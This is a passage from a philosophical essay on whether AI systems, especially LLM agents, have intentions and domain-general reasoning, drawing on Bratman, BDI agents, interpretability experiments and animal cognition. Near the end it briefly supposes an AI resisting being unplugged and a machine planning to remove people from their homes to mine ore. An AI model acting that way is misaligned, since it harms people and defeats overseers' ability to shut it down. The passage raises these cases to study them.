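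The dispute depends on that premise, and whether it is true depends on what "intrinsic" means in the second premise. Keshet describes an intrinsic state as one that has meaning for the system itself. If this means that the system uses the state to track something, can get it wrong, and acts on it without anyone interpreting it, then the fourth premise is a claim about how particular machines work. The Othello experiments are evidence against that claim as applied to all transformers, but they are much weaker evidence that any transformer has desires. If it means that the system must experience the state as meaningful, the fourth premise may well be true, but the second then makes consciousness a condition of having commitments. Searle held that real intentionality requires consciousness. A functionalist would ask why a state that tracks the world, guides action and can be wrong must also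 feel like something to count as a belief.

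## Telling an intention from a desire or a prediction

A coding agent might represent a fault in one file and rank a working program above a broken one, yet never settle on what to do. It could reconsider all its options before writing each line. To judge whether it has intentions as well as beliefs and desires, we need to know what difference settling on an action makes. Bratman's planning theory gives the fullest account of that difference.

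### What an intention adds to a desire

Suppose a man wants to spend August in Lisbon but would also like to stay at home and finish a book. In March he decides to go to Lisbon. He stops weighing the question, and he turns down a fortnight's work in Oslo that would clash with the trip. He doesn't reconsider each time he reads about the heat. He also has to settle things such as how to get there and who will water the plants, which he had no need to do while he merely wanted to go.

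He can do all this without a complete plan, and may not choose a hotel until July. Bratman (2016) describes plans as partial in this way. They settle some questions about the future, and the planner then has to find a way to carry out what is settled, ruling out any that conflict with it.

Intentions answer to norms that ordinary desires escape:

- Consistency: it must be possible, as far as the agent believes, to carry out all her intentions together.
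- Means-end coherence: she must intend the steps that she believes her end now requires.
- Stability: she should not drop or reopen an intention without good reason.

The *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* adds a norm called agglomerativity, a pressure to combine separate intentions into one. If a man intends to be in Lisbon all August and also intends to be at his mother's birthday party in Leeds on the tenth, each intention is fine alone, but he can't carry out both. There is no such pressure to combine desires. Metapsychology's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's book, points out that people are allowed to dream, so we can want an end without intending any means to it.

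People often double-book themselves, so breaking these norms doesn't prove that someone has no intentions. How they respond when they notice is better evidence. The man will probably change his flights or apologise to his mother. If he noticed the clash and felt no need to do anything about it, we would start to doubt that he had intended both.

Stability is the hardest of the norms to justify. If the Oslo job is now the better option, it is unclear why his decision in March should matter. If Lisbon is still better, he would choose it again without the norm. Bratman answers by evaluating habits of reconsidering rather than single occasions. Someone who reopened every decision would waste a lot of effort, and nobody could rely on him. So a habit of leaving decisions alone can be reasonable even though it sometimes makes him miss a better option.

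An agent could also have a more limited kind of intention. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* distinguishes intending to start a car later today from intending to start it now. The campus robot that recalculates its next movement ten times a second has nothing like an intention to act later. It might have something like an intention to act now, but that intention would differ very little from its strongest desire at that instant.

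### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, a paper of 1990, turned this theory into a specification for artificial agents. They did it by stating when an agent may drop a goal. Their central definition is that of a persistent goal, which Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a thesis that examines and repairs their logic, sets out in a form close to this:

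P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)]

Here x is an agent and p is a state of affairs, such as the parcel being at the library. LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point, and □¬p means that p will never be true. The first two conditions require the robot to believe that the parcel isn't at the library yet, and to have the goal that it be there later. The third commits the robot to keeping that goal at least until it believes either that the parcel has arrived or that it never will. A robot that dropped the goal because a pigeon crossed its path would meet the first two conditions but not the third.

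The definition has the merit of not committing an agent to every consequence it foresees. The robot may believe that the trip will wear down its tyres without having a persistent goal of wearing them down. If someone fitted tyres that never wore down, the robot would have no reason to look for another way to damage them. Creel notes that the definition handles many such cases, though not all.

Cohen and Levesque then defined intending an action as a persistent goal with a special content:

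INTEND(x, a) ≡ P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a))

The question mark stands for a test that a condition holds, and the semicolon means "and then". So x is committed to having done a immediately after believing that a was about to happen. Requiring this belief excludes accidents. When the voltage sagged and the robot's hatch fell open at the right door, the robot had not believed it was about to open the hatch, so the accident would not fulfil an intention to open it.

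But the definition relies on a prediction to exclude accidents, and a prediction may not be enough. Suppose the robot monitors its battery and predicts that the hatch is about to drop. The robot now has the required belief, but the hatch still falls open because of a fault. The logic can exclude this case only if we have already decided that the robot didn't open the hatch. Davidson's climber example raised the same question of whether an event was something the agent did.

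The computer scientist Munindar Singh found another problem in 1992. Cohen and Levesque assumed that nobody pursues a goal forever, and they defined a persistent goal as one that an agent drops only after believing it achieved or impossible. Suppose an agent has a persistent goal p, is always right when he believes p, and never comes to believe that p is impossible before dropping the goal. He must eventually drop it, and he can do so only after believing that p has been achieved. Since he is always right about this, p must come true. In Singh's example, the persistent goal is that the German chancellor Helmut Kohl be on top of Mount Everest. It follows from the theory that Kohl will be on the summit at some point, even if nobody does anything to get him there.

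Singh also showed that an agent could not intend the same action twice in a row. To have a persistent goal, an agent must believe that the goal has not yet been achieved, and a lumberjack who has just swung his axe cannot believe that he hasn't. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007), a paper that grew out of the thesis, solves this by tying each action to an expected outcome. The lumberjack can intend a second swing because he wants a deeper cut. To deal with Kohl, the paper replaces the assumption about giving up with one about procrastination, that a committed agent eventually settles on something to do about its goal unless it comes to believe that the goal is impossible. The paper also allows a weaker kind of intention, in which the agent is committed to a result but has not yet worked out how to get it, like the man without a hotel.

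These repairs suggest that a machine's goal is an intention only if it persists and leads the machine to find and take its own steps toward it. A persistent goal that happens to be met without such steps is not an intention.

### A control loop for a delivery robot

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain why an engineer would give a machine intentions. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. Under classical decision theory, a system would choose the best action from its beliefs and desires, and choose again whenever anything changed, which can use up the time in which it should have been acting. An ordinary computer program, once started, runs to the end, so it can continue a course of action that no longer makes sense. Rao and Georgeff's solution is to store the chosen course of action, which they call an intention, and limit how often the system reconsiders it.

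Their control loop repeats a fixed series of steps. Suppose a campus robot running this loop receives a parcel for the library, and a tree has fallen across the shortest route.

1. The option generator reads the queue of recent events, finds the delivery request, and returns the plans that could meet it. One follows the north path and a longer one goes past the chapel.
2. The deliberator selects the north path.
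3. The system adds this plan to its intentions.
4. It carries out one basic action, which takes the robot to the first junction.
5. It collects new events from outside, including a camera report of the fallen tree.
6. It drops whatever it has achieved, in this case the step of reaching the junction.
7. It drops whatever has become impossible. The north path goes, but the delivery stays, because the robot can still reach the library.

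The loop then starts again with the fallen tree in the queue, and the option generator returns the chapel route.

When the robot loses the path, it keeps its intention to deliver the parcel because the practical version of the system stores each intention as a stack of plans, with the most general at the bottom. "Deliver the parcel" might be at the bottom, with "reach the library" above it and "take the north path" on top. The system can remove the top plan and look for another that serves the one below, which is a simple mechanical form of means-end reasoning.

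Rao and Georgeff also describe several degrees of commitment. A blindly committed robot rejects any belief that conflicts with its plan, so it keeps driving at the tree. A single-minded robot gives up the path when it believes the path is blocked. An open-minded robot will also give up the delivery if its desires change, perhaps because the library has cancelled the order. Rao and Georgeff leave the choice to the designer, since the best strategy depends on the job.

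They tested the approach on air traffic with a system called OASIS, which was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data when they wrote. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. The agent that set the landing order was single-minded, meaning that it kept to its sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still meet its slot, the agent did not recalculate the sequence, although decision theory would have required it to.

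The main reason to say that a BDI robot has intentions is that its stored plan does much of what Bratman describes. The plan ends deliberation, persists through small changes, prompts a search for means, and has to be compatible with the robot's other plans. The data structure's name isn't evidence, because a programmer can call a variable "intention" even if no other part of the program ever reads it. Rao and Georgeff also say that a system which fits their specification need not contain a separate component for each attitude, so the lack of a component labeled "intention" in an LLM doesn't show that the LLM has no intentions.

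### When commitment pays

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested the value of commitment in 1991, using a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation. An agent moves around a grid and delivers tiles to holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear, so a hole may vanish while the agent is on its way. Their results supported a strategy called filtering, in which an agent commits to the goals it has adopted and tends to ignore new options that conflict with them.

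In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated and extended the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to manage fuel and build stockpiles, and scored more for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. She compared fourteen levels of commitment at eleven rates of change, running fifty-one trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its options before completing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

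The most committed agent did better on average at every rate of change. The difference was not enormous, but it was statistically significant in all but the slowest and fastest of the eleven worlds. In the slowest, the agents usually had time to think as well as act, so reconsidering did little harm. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything. Commitment helped most in between, where the agent had many new options and too little time to consider them.

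This supports Bratman's defence of stability for agents that need time to think. It would not apply to a machine that could deliberate without using time or computing power, but no such machine exists, and an LLM agent uses both when it rethinks its whole approach after each step. Tileworld is deliberately artificial, though, and has no other people who might depend on the agent's plans. Pollack's filtering also includes an override for options that seem important enough, so the agent does not keep to its plan no matter what. An agent with intentions should hold to its plan through minor changes and reconsider when something important happens, and an observer can test for that pattern.

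### What would count as an intention in a language model

An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Software adds one of these pieces to the text, and the model calculates again. No part of this process is labeled an intention, so if the system has intentions, they must be patterns in the network's activity or plans in the text it writes and later reads.

In "Intention-like representations in language models?", the philosopher Iwan Williams examines whether LLMs have internal representations that resemble intentions and are distinct from beliefs or credences (degrees of belief), according to AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*. The features he considers include directive function and planning.

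An example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) helps to explain directive function. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man buys margarine and the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list. If the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he bought. A state with a directive function is like the man's list, which the shopping is supposed to fit, whereas the detective's list is supposed to fit the shopping.

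LLMs are hard to classify by this test because they are trained mostly to predict text but are used to produce it. During most of its training, an LLM is like the detective, since it predicts what a human writer put next and is wrong if the writer put something else. When it generates text, it is like the shopper, since its prediction helps to produce the next word and there is no writer for it to be wrong about. A representation the model learned for predicting where someone else's sentence was going can therefore help determine where its own sentence goes.

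David Velleman has argued that an intention is a kind of expectation that the agent makes true, motivated by a desire for it to be true. An LLM could fairly easily meet the first part of this description. The second part is harder to establish, because the model would need a desire for its prediction to come true, not just a mechanism that turns predictions into words. On Bratman's view, an intention also puts pressure on the agent to find means and avoid conflicts, which even a very reliable self-prediction does not.

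Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that LLM outputs have no literal meaning. Their premises are that the outputs would need certain kinds of intention behind them to have such meaning, and that LLMs cannot plausibly have those kinds. Someone could accept this argument and still think that an LLM agent intends to fix a program, because the intentions that give words their meaning may require more of an agent than an intention to get a test to pass. Similarly, a dog may intend to dig up a bone without being able to mean anything by a sentence.

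### Planning a rhyme

The rhyme experiment by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues is the clearest case of an LLM preparing for something it has not yet written. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began, so the model had not waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

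They then changed the model's activity at that point. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended with "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended with "green", even though this spoiled the rhyme. So the early representation forecast the last word and also affected the words before it, which the model chose so that the line could lead up to that ending.

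This is good evidence of a directive function and a little means-end reasoning, but weaker evidence that the model had settled on anything, because two incompatible endings were active at once. They may have been more like options under consideration than an intention. To test for commitment, we could let the model begin its line, force an awkward word into the middle, and see whether it found another way to reach the same ending. If it switched to whichever ending had become easiest, the original ending would have guided the line without the model being committed to it.

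Not all models plan in this way. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Jatin Nainani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, improvised its rhyme on the same poetry task. On programming problems it switched between planning and improvising, even from one piece of text to the next. We therefore cannot infer from one model's couplet that language models in general plan, or from Gemma's results that larger models don't.

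Even in the best rhyme result, the plan lasts for only a few words, while the man's plan for Lisbon has to survive five months, several changes of mood and a job offer. An LLM agent that works for hours can make up some of the difference by writing its plan down and rereading it, as people do with diaries. Whether the written plan is part of an intention depends on how the agent uses it.

### Disowning an output

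If a model plans what it will write, it might be able to notice when its output does not match the plan. Anthropic's 2025 study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested this by asking a model for the first word that came to mind after a sentence about a crooked painting, then editing the transcript so that the model appeared to have answered "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically apologised and called the word an accident.

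That reply proves little by itself, because anyone reading the transcript could see that "bread" was out of place. So the researchers repeated the test, this time inserting a representation of bread into the model's activity from before the answer. The model then tended to accept the word as its own and gave a reason for choosing it. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the model's judgement must have depended partly on its earlier internal state.

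The researchers describe this as recalling a prior intention, but the model may only have checked whether "bread" was a word it had been likely to produce. A person can similarly recall feeling a hiccup coming without having intended it. The inserted representation would make "bread" seem more expected whether the model treats such states as intentions or as predictions. To tell these apart, we would need to test a word that the model expected to produce but had reason to avoid.

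The ability was also unreliable. In a related test, models had to notice that the researchers had inserted a concept and say which one, and the best model succeeded only about a fifth of the time. This is only weak evidence against its having intentions because, as Creel observes, an agent can have a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense without knowing the condition that makes it persistent. An agent may therefore be wrong about its own commitments, as people often are. The experiment is better evidence about what models can report than about whether they intend anything.

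### Stated plans, self-predictions and unstable preferences

It is easy to mistake a stated plan for an intention. An LLM agent may announce that it will run the tests before changing the code, then change the code first. If it does this regularly, the announcement doesn't express an intention. We can test whether a plan guides what the agent does by altering the plan and checking whether the agent's behavior changes. If we replace "edit the login file" with "edit the payment file" in the agent's notes, an agent that relies on them should either go to the payment file or notice that something is wrong.

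Thomas Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured a similar gap between reasoning and action. They gave Gemma 2 models a task that resembles choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. A good player must sometimes try an option that has not paid well so far, in case it turns out to be better. The largest model they tested gave correct reasoning 87 per cent of the time. But when its reasoning was correct, it still chose the option that had paid best so far in 58 per cent of cases, and the option that was best by its own calculation in only 21 per cent.

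A person who worked out the right choice and then made another would show weakness of will, or perhaps just inattention. The model's written calculation and its choice seem more likely to have depended on partly separate processes. Further training with rewards narrowed the gap between them, so it isn't a fixed feature of such systems. Gemma 2 is also much less capable than current agents, and the percentages should not be applied to them. Still, the finding shows why a correct argument for an action is poor evidence that the system has formed an intention to perform it.

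A correct self-prediction can also be mistaken for an intention. Suppose an agent says that it will open the error log next, and it does. It might have decided to open the log, or it might only have learned that agents in its position usually do. If the log is missing, an agent that intended to read it should look for a copy or another source of the same information, while an agent that had only predicted its next step has no reason to. But searching for a missing file is a common pattern in the text that models learn from, so a test needs several different obstacles, including some unusual ones.

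Looking inside the network can help, but it does not replace these tests. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a natural method for classifying internal states, which is to list the functions that define belief, desire and intention, then check whether a state performs exactly one of those sets of functions. The paper argues that ecological worries, which concern whether a state does the same thing in ordinary use as in experiments, undermine the method in standard cases. For example, a representation that steers one couplet in an experiment may do something different in a long conversation.

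Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, have an LLM agent find its way across a grid to a goal. They compare its moves with the best possible ones as they vary the grid's size and the density of obstacles, and they also examine the model's internal representations. This is a sensible way to look for goals, but testing for an intention would also require comparing an agent that keeps to a route it has chosen with one that finds an equally good move at each square without having chosen a route.

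Preferences that change with the wording of a question raise a different problem. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked LLMs to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether the answers fitted a single ranking. Larger models were more coherent; for instance, they were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is some evidence that their answers come from a stable ordering and are not invented each time. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural preferences LLMs expressed in surveys changed with the format of the questions.

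The two findings are compatible, since a model can be consistent under one way of asking and inconsistent across several. Neither is directly about intentions. The man who decided on Lisbon may still give different answers about whether he would rather be at home, depending on how we ask and how hot it is that day. If he has really decided, he will book the flight whichever answer he gives. An LLM agent should pass a similar test. Once it has chosen a way to repair a program, a reworded message with no new information should not make it do something else.

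## Testing whether the capacity extends across domains

A delivery robot might keep to its plans and get around every obstacle on a campus, but be unable to use what it knows for anything except deliveries. It may have learned that the north path floods after rain, but that knowledge would make no difference to its answer if someone asked it where to hold a picnic. People who require domain-generality suspect that such a robot only looks as if it reasons, and that its makers did the reasoning themselves when they linked one kind of input to one kind of response.

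René Descartes had a similar suspicion in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He imagined machines that looked like people and copied our actions as closely as possible, and he proposed two tests for telling them apart from us. The first was whether they could arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to them. The second was whether their competence extended to every kind of action. He thought they might do many things as well as we do or better but would fail at others, which would show that they did not act from knowledge. Reason, he wrote, is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each act. He thought it practically impossible for one machine to contain enough arrangements for everything that happens in life.

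Descartes applied the same reasoning to animals, some of which are more skilful than we are at certain tasks but show no skill at many others. He took this unevenness as a sign that they have no reason at all, since a clock, which is only wheels and weights, also measures time better than we can.

Descartes's argument assumes that a machine must have a separate arrangement for each act. That was a fair assumption in 1637, but a modern computer can run one procedure over any facts in its memory. The argument still works against a machine that contains only ready-made responses.

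### What Evans and Stich required

In a 1982 book, the philosopher Gareth Evans turned the idea into a condition on having thoughts. *The generality of particular thought* discusses his generality constraint, under which someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a has other properties and that other things are F. For example, a child who can think that the bath is hot and that the kettle is full can also think that the kettle is hot. If she couldn't, we would doubt that she was thinking about heat at all, since she might just feel alarmed by baths. The constraint covers only a reasonable range of things and properties, so she need not be able to think that Tuesday is full. Philosophers disagree about how strong the constraint should be, and the article defends a weaker version than Evans's.

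While Evans was concerned with which thoughts a creature can have, Stephen Stich was concerned with what it can do with them. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stich called beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help someone infer almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. He contrasted beliefs with "subdoxastic" states, which carry information and help produce beliefs but have few other uses.

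Suppose a speaker's brain stores a rule of English grammar that lets her judge sentences, though she could not state it. She then comes to believe that if English has this rule, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will not conclude that he is mistaken, even though the information she needs is in her head. A linguist who believed that English has the rule probably would. In another of Stich's examples, the visual system detects tiny differences between the images in our two eyes and uses them to judge distance, but we can't use this information to work out much else.

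Stich allowed that subdoxastic states might take part in inference within their own small systems, so on his view a system could do some reasoning without having beliefs. He also thought that people can normally become conscious of their beliefs, but his point about inference does not depend on that.

### Ten beliefs and ten desires

A household robot might have ten beliefs and ten desires. Its beliefs include that rain is coming, that the neighbour owns a ladder and that the corner shop shuts at six. Its desires include dry washing, a clear gutter and dinner ready by seven. Each belief could be relevant to each desire, which gives 100 pairings to consider. In most pairings the two are unrelated, like the neighbour's ladder and dinner, but a system that reasons should be able to work that out.

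One version of the robot has eight stored responses, each tied to a particular pairing of a belief and a desire. For example, it brings in the washing when it expects rain and borrows the ladder when the gutter needs clearing. If its makers chose the eight most useful pairings, it may behave sensibly for weeks. Another version has no stored responses. It takes any belief and any desire and computes whether the belief suggests a way to satisfy the desire. The two versions do the same things on the eight pairings the makers chose.

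Then the lift breaks down, and both robots register it. The robot that computes its responses now has 11 × 10 = 110 pairings, ten more than before. It can order the shopping in smaller loads, or warn a dinner guest who has a bad knee. The robot with stored responses still has eight, so its new belief doesn't affect what it does until somebody writes a ninth.

Reasoning usually needs more than one belief at a time, which makes the gap much wider. Ten beliefs form 45 pairs, so with ten desires there are 450 ways to combine two beliefs with one desire. An eleventh belief adds ten more pairs, and therefore 100 more combinations. If the robot can use any set of its beliefs, including none, ten beliefs and ten desires give 2¹⁰ × 10 = 10,240 combinations, and each further belief doubles the total.

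A manufacturer could still list all of the original hundred pairings, and a robot that used this list would match the other robot for a while. We could tell them apart only by teaching them something new, so a test of domain-generality has to use facts and goals that the makers did not anticipate.

### People forget to use what they know

Nobody meets this requirement all the time. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes a driver named Ben, who learns from an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he needs another route, but he still drives toward the bridge the next two mornings. He forgets to leave extra time for the longer journey. He also persuades his spouse to fetch the dry cleaning, although his new route goes right past the cleaner's.

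*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* uses cases of conflicting behaviour to challenge the idea that only the states we express in words are sophisticated enough to be beliefs. The paper argues that states that show up only in behaviour are equally good candidates, because both kinds meet tests such as Stich's imperfectly.

We can allow for Ben by treating domain-generality as an ability, which an agent can have without using it on a given morning. If someone reminded him about the bridge while he was planning his errands, he would change his plans. Reminding the robot with eight stored responses that the lift is broken would not change what it does.

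### Hurley's islands

Descartes took animals' skill at some tasks but not others to show that they have no reason. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued instead, in *Making sense of animals*, that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they act for reasons of their own but cannot carry those reasons into other contexts. She first set out this view in *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons* (2003).

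Hurley thought that philosophers overintellectualise the mind because they start from reasons for believing things. Justifying a belief may well require general concepts, but acting to get food need not. She set two conditions for acting on one's own reasons. The agent must be able to pursue one end by different means and use one means for different ends, so that what it does depends on its aims and perceptions together. It must also be able to make mistakes.

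The possibility of mistakes is the harder condition to explain. If a thermostat heats an empty house all night, nothing in the device determines whether it missed its target or met a different one. Hurley thought animals differ from thermostats because their control systems are much more complex and evolution has given them functions they can fail to perform. She admitted that she had no conclusive argument for this, but she didn't think general concepts would help explain mistakes. Most of us can infer that if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, then A is bigger than C. If someone makes this inference about people but not about trees, we can still ask whether they have misapplied a general rule or correctly applied one that covers only people.

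Some of her evidence came from rats. Rats learn to approach the place where food usually arrives, and they also learn to press a lever for food. They keep approaching the place even when doing so prevents the food from coming, but they press the lever less when pressing stops producing food. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that only the lever pressing is intentional, since only it responds to information about what the action causes. However, the pattern reverses when the food loses its appeal. After experimenters had paired sugar with nausea, the rats immediately approached the feeding place less, but they needed a reminder, a little like Ben, and kept pressing the lever until they had encountered the sugar again.

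Hurley's best-known example is a chimpanzee named Sheba. The psychologist Sarah Boysen let her point to one of two dishes of sweets, then gave that dish to another chimpanzee and the other dish to Sheba. To get more sweets, Sheba had to point to the smaller pile, but she kept pointing to the larger one. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals Sheba had already learned. Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number and got the larger reward. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba went back to pointing to the larger pile.

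Sheba may have understood the rule throughout but been unable to stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile. Hurley preferred to think that the numerals made the reason available to her. In a later experiment, chimpanzees sometimes had to choose between a dish of sweets and a numeral. If self-control were the problem, sweets should be especially hard to resist when the alternative is a symbol, yet three of the five chimpanzees did as well as they had with numerals alone. But Hurley noted that later studies of these mixed choices gave different results. She said her argument required only that an animal could gain access to a reason through numerals, which is a much weaker claim than that Sheba did.

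Some kinds of reasoning may be confined to social situations. Monkeys seem to infer from an early age that if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C, whereas primates need intensive training to make the same kind of inference about objects in a laboratory. Chimpanzees may also take account of what others have seen in some situations but not in others. In one set of experiments, low-ranking chimpanzees went for food more often when a dominant rival had not seen where it was. In a cooperative version, a helper watched someone put food in one of two boxes and then left, and the boxes changed places. When the helper came back and indicated the wrong box, the chimpanzees chose it, although children over five did not. Hurley suggested that chimpanzees might reason about what others know when they compete for food but not when they cooperate over it. She called this speculative, and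 the low-ranking chimpanzees may just have learned not to go for food when a particular rival had been present.

People have islands too. Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which ones they should turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but between 90 and 95 per cent choose D alone or D and 3. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that people do get the right answer when the task is to catch cheats who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. What people say is evidence that they have general concepts and sometimes fail to use them, so Hurley did not conclude that they lack such concepts. She thought that language connects our islands.

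### The replies to Hurley

Two philosophers published commentaries on her 2003 article. Kim Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agreed that animals can fall between full intentional agents and creatures of habit, and that mapping this middle ground is important. But he doubted that our everyday talk of beliefs, desires and reasons is the right way to map it. If we use this talk mainly to make sense of one another, act together and decide who is responsible, we don't need it for animals. And if it describes the mechanisms in human heads poorly, it is unlikely to describe those in animals' heads any better.

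Peter Godfrey-Smith (2003), in *Folk Psychology Under Stress*, raised a question about her framework, which refines the same everyday talk. Philosophers have not settled how far words such as "belief" are meant to refer to parts of the mind's causal organisation, and that dispute affects her account of animals.

Hurley replied to Sterelny that people have worked alongside animals for most of history and have found it natural to interpret them. She added that we want to understand people we will only ever read about, so interpretation can't be valuable only because it helps us coordinate. She denied that an animal's reasons must correspond to separate parts of its brain. She also considered it biologically irrelevant that a creature might produce all the right behaviour from a look-up table (a huge list of stored responses), because no animal works like that.

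It is harder to say that everyday talk of beliefs and reasons has no use when the agent is a machine. We already give LLM agents instructions in English and work alongside them, and someone has to be held responsible for the damage they do. But Hurley's dismissal of look-up tables does not carry over to machines, because engineers can build such tables, and the robot with eight stored responses is a small example. To find out whether a machine combines ends with means, we need to test it with something new or examine how it works inside.

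### How much generality to require

The strictest standard would require that an agent can combine any of its beliefs with any of its desires. Chimpanzees and rats would fail if Hurley is right about them, and human infants probably would too. Adults would pass only if we count the combinations they could make with a reminder.

A more moderate standard would require an agent to act in several domains and to apply what it learned in some of them to others. A dog passes easily, because if it knows how to open the garden gate, it can use that skill to look for food, greet its owner or get away from a bath. A chess computer and the campus robot fail. So does a phone with a chess program, a map and a translator, because nothing in the map helps the translator.

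We could also drop the requirement and keep only Hurley's two conditions. A rat that could do nothing intentionally except press a lever for food would then qualify, but the thermostat and the rat's habit of approaching the feeding place still would not.

The strict standard describes the full capacity well, but it seems too demanding as a condition for having the capacity at all. List thinks that great apes very plausibly have free will, and it would be odd to deny this because Sheba could not resist a dish of sweets. Having no requirement is risky with machines, because a designer can build a single island for a particular purpose and do most of the reasoning in advance. The moderate standard is a better threshold. Above it, an agent can have more or less of the capacity, depending on how many of its beliefs it can apply to how many of its desires.

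### Whether AlphaZero could become a general agent

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player. DeepMind used one learning method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so the method was more general than any network it produced.

Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg (2020) argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that a program like AlphaZero cannot turn itself into a general agent. They call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it leads the rabbit to want salad when it believes there is salad nearby, and would lead it to want other things if it had other beliefs. AlphaZero's only desire is to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it instead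 wanted to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play.

Their argument has four steps.

1. The world can confirm or correct a belief, but it cannot supply a desire. A man can find out whether it is raining by looking through the window, but looking will not make him want rain unless he already wants something that rain would bring.
2. An agent can therefore get a new desire only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
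3. A desire cannot produce another desire that is more productive than itself. AlphaZero can go from wanting a winning position to wanting to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not to wanting paper clips.
4. An agent with only unproductive desires will therefore stay specialised, however much it learns, unless something outside it intervenes.

Jebari and Lundborg direct this conclusion against a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a narrow system becomes a general agent as a by-product of getting better at its task. They accept that people could build a general agent on purpose. They also imagine a machine that wants to make pig iron from iron ore and seems specialised only because it knows so little. When it discovers ore under people's homes, it starts planning to remove them. They say that neither this machine nor the evolution of animals is a counterexample. The machine's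 desire was productive from the start, while natural selection acts on a creature from outside and took billions of years.

A critic replied on an online forum that the argument confuses two ways a system can acquire a desire, by reasoning from desires it already has and by being modified, as happens in training. A network that learns to play the computer game StarCraft starts with no desires and ends up with something like a desire to win, which it can't have derived from an earlier desire. Jebari and Lundborg could say that the training procedure is an outside influence, but we could equally treat the network and the procedure as one system that modifies itself. The critic thought this choice was arbitrary. If so, the distinction between becoming a general agent from within and becoming one through outside influence is arbitrary too.

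Jebari and Lundborg also credit thermostats and robot vacuum cleaners with very unproductive desires. The critic replied that these should not count as desires, since by such a loose standard even a rock could have them. Someone else pointed out in the discussion below the reply that a model trained to predict human writing might learn to act like a general agent, because general agents produced the writing.

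Another problem with the third step of the argument is that it comes close to being true by definition. If one desire gives rise to another, then anything the derived desire leads an agent to do, the original desire also leads it to do. We therefore can't tell from a desire's wording how productive it is, because that depends on the beliefs available to combine with it. If AlphaZero could represent that a cleaner was about to unplug the computer, its desire for a winning position might give rise to a desire to stop him. But it can't represent anything like that, because its inputs are all about pieces and squares.

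Jebari and Lundborg could answer that AlphaZero's instruction covers only the choice of moves, so no belief about cleaners would be relevant to it. They may be right about AlphaZero, but their argument does not show that LLM agents are narrow. An LLM agent gets its goals from training and users, and the argument allows these outside influences. An LLM agent also has information about nearly every subject, so we need to test whether it can use this information for whatever goal it has.

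### Giving an agent a new fact and an unrelated goal

The most direct test follows from the example of the household robots. We give the agent a new fact in one setting. Later, in another setting, we give it a goal to which the fact is relevant, without mentioning the fact again. For instance, an office agent repairing a web page might read a message saying that the Leeds branch is now closed on Fridays. Days later, a manager asks it to send a laptop to that branch as soon as possible, and the courier can deliver on Friday or Monday. If the agent can combine its beliefs and desires freely, it should choose Monday or ask whether anyone will be there on Friday.

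A single success could be luck, so we should repeat the test with a message saying that the branch shuts on Mondays, to see whether the choice changes, and with no message, to see what the agent does by default. The facts should be invented so that the agent cannot have learned them in training. Most of them should also be irrelevant, because otherwise an LLM could succeed by assuming that every odd detail will matter later. With ten facts and ten goals, we could pick at random from the hundred possible pairings and record how often the agent uses a fact when it is relevant and ignores it when it is not.

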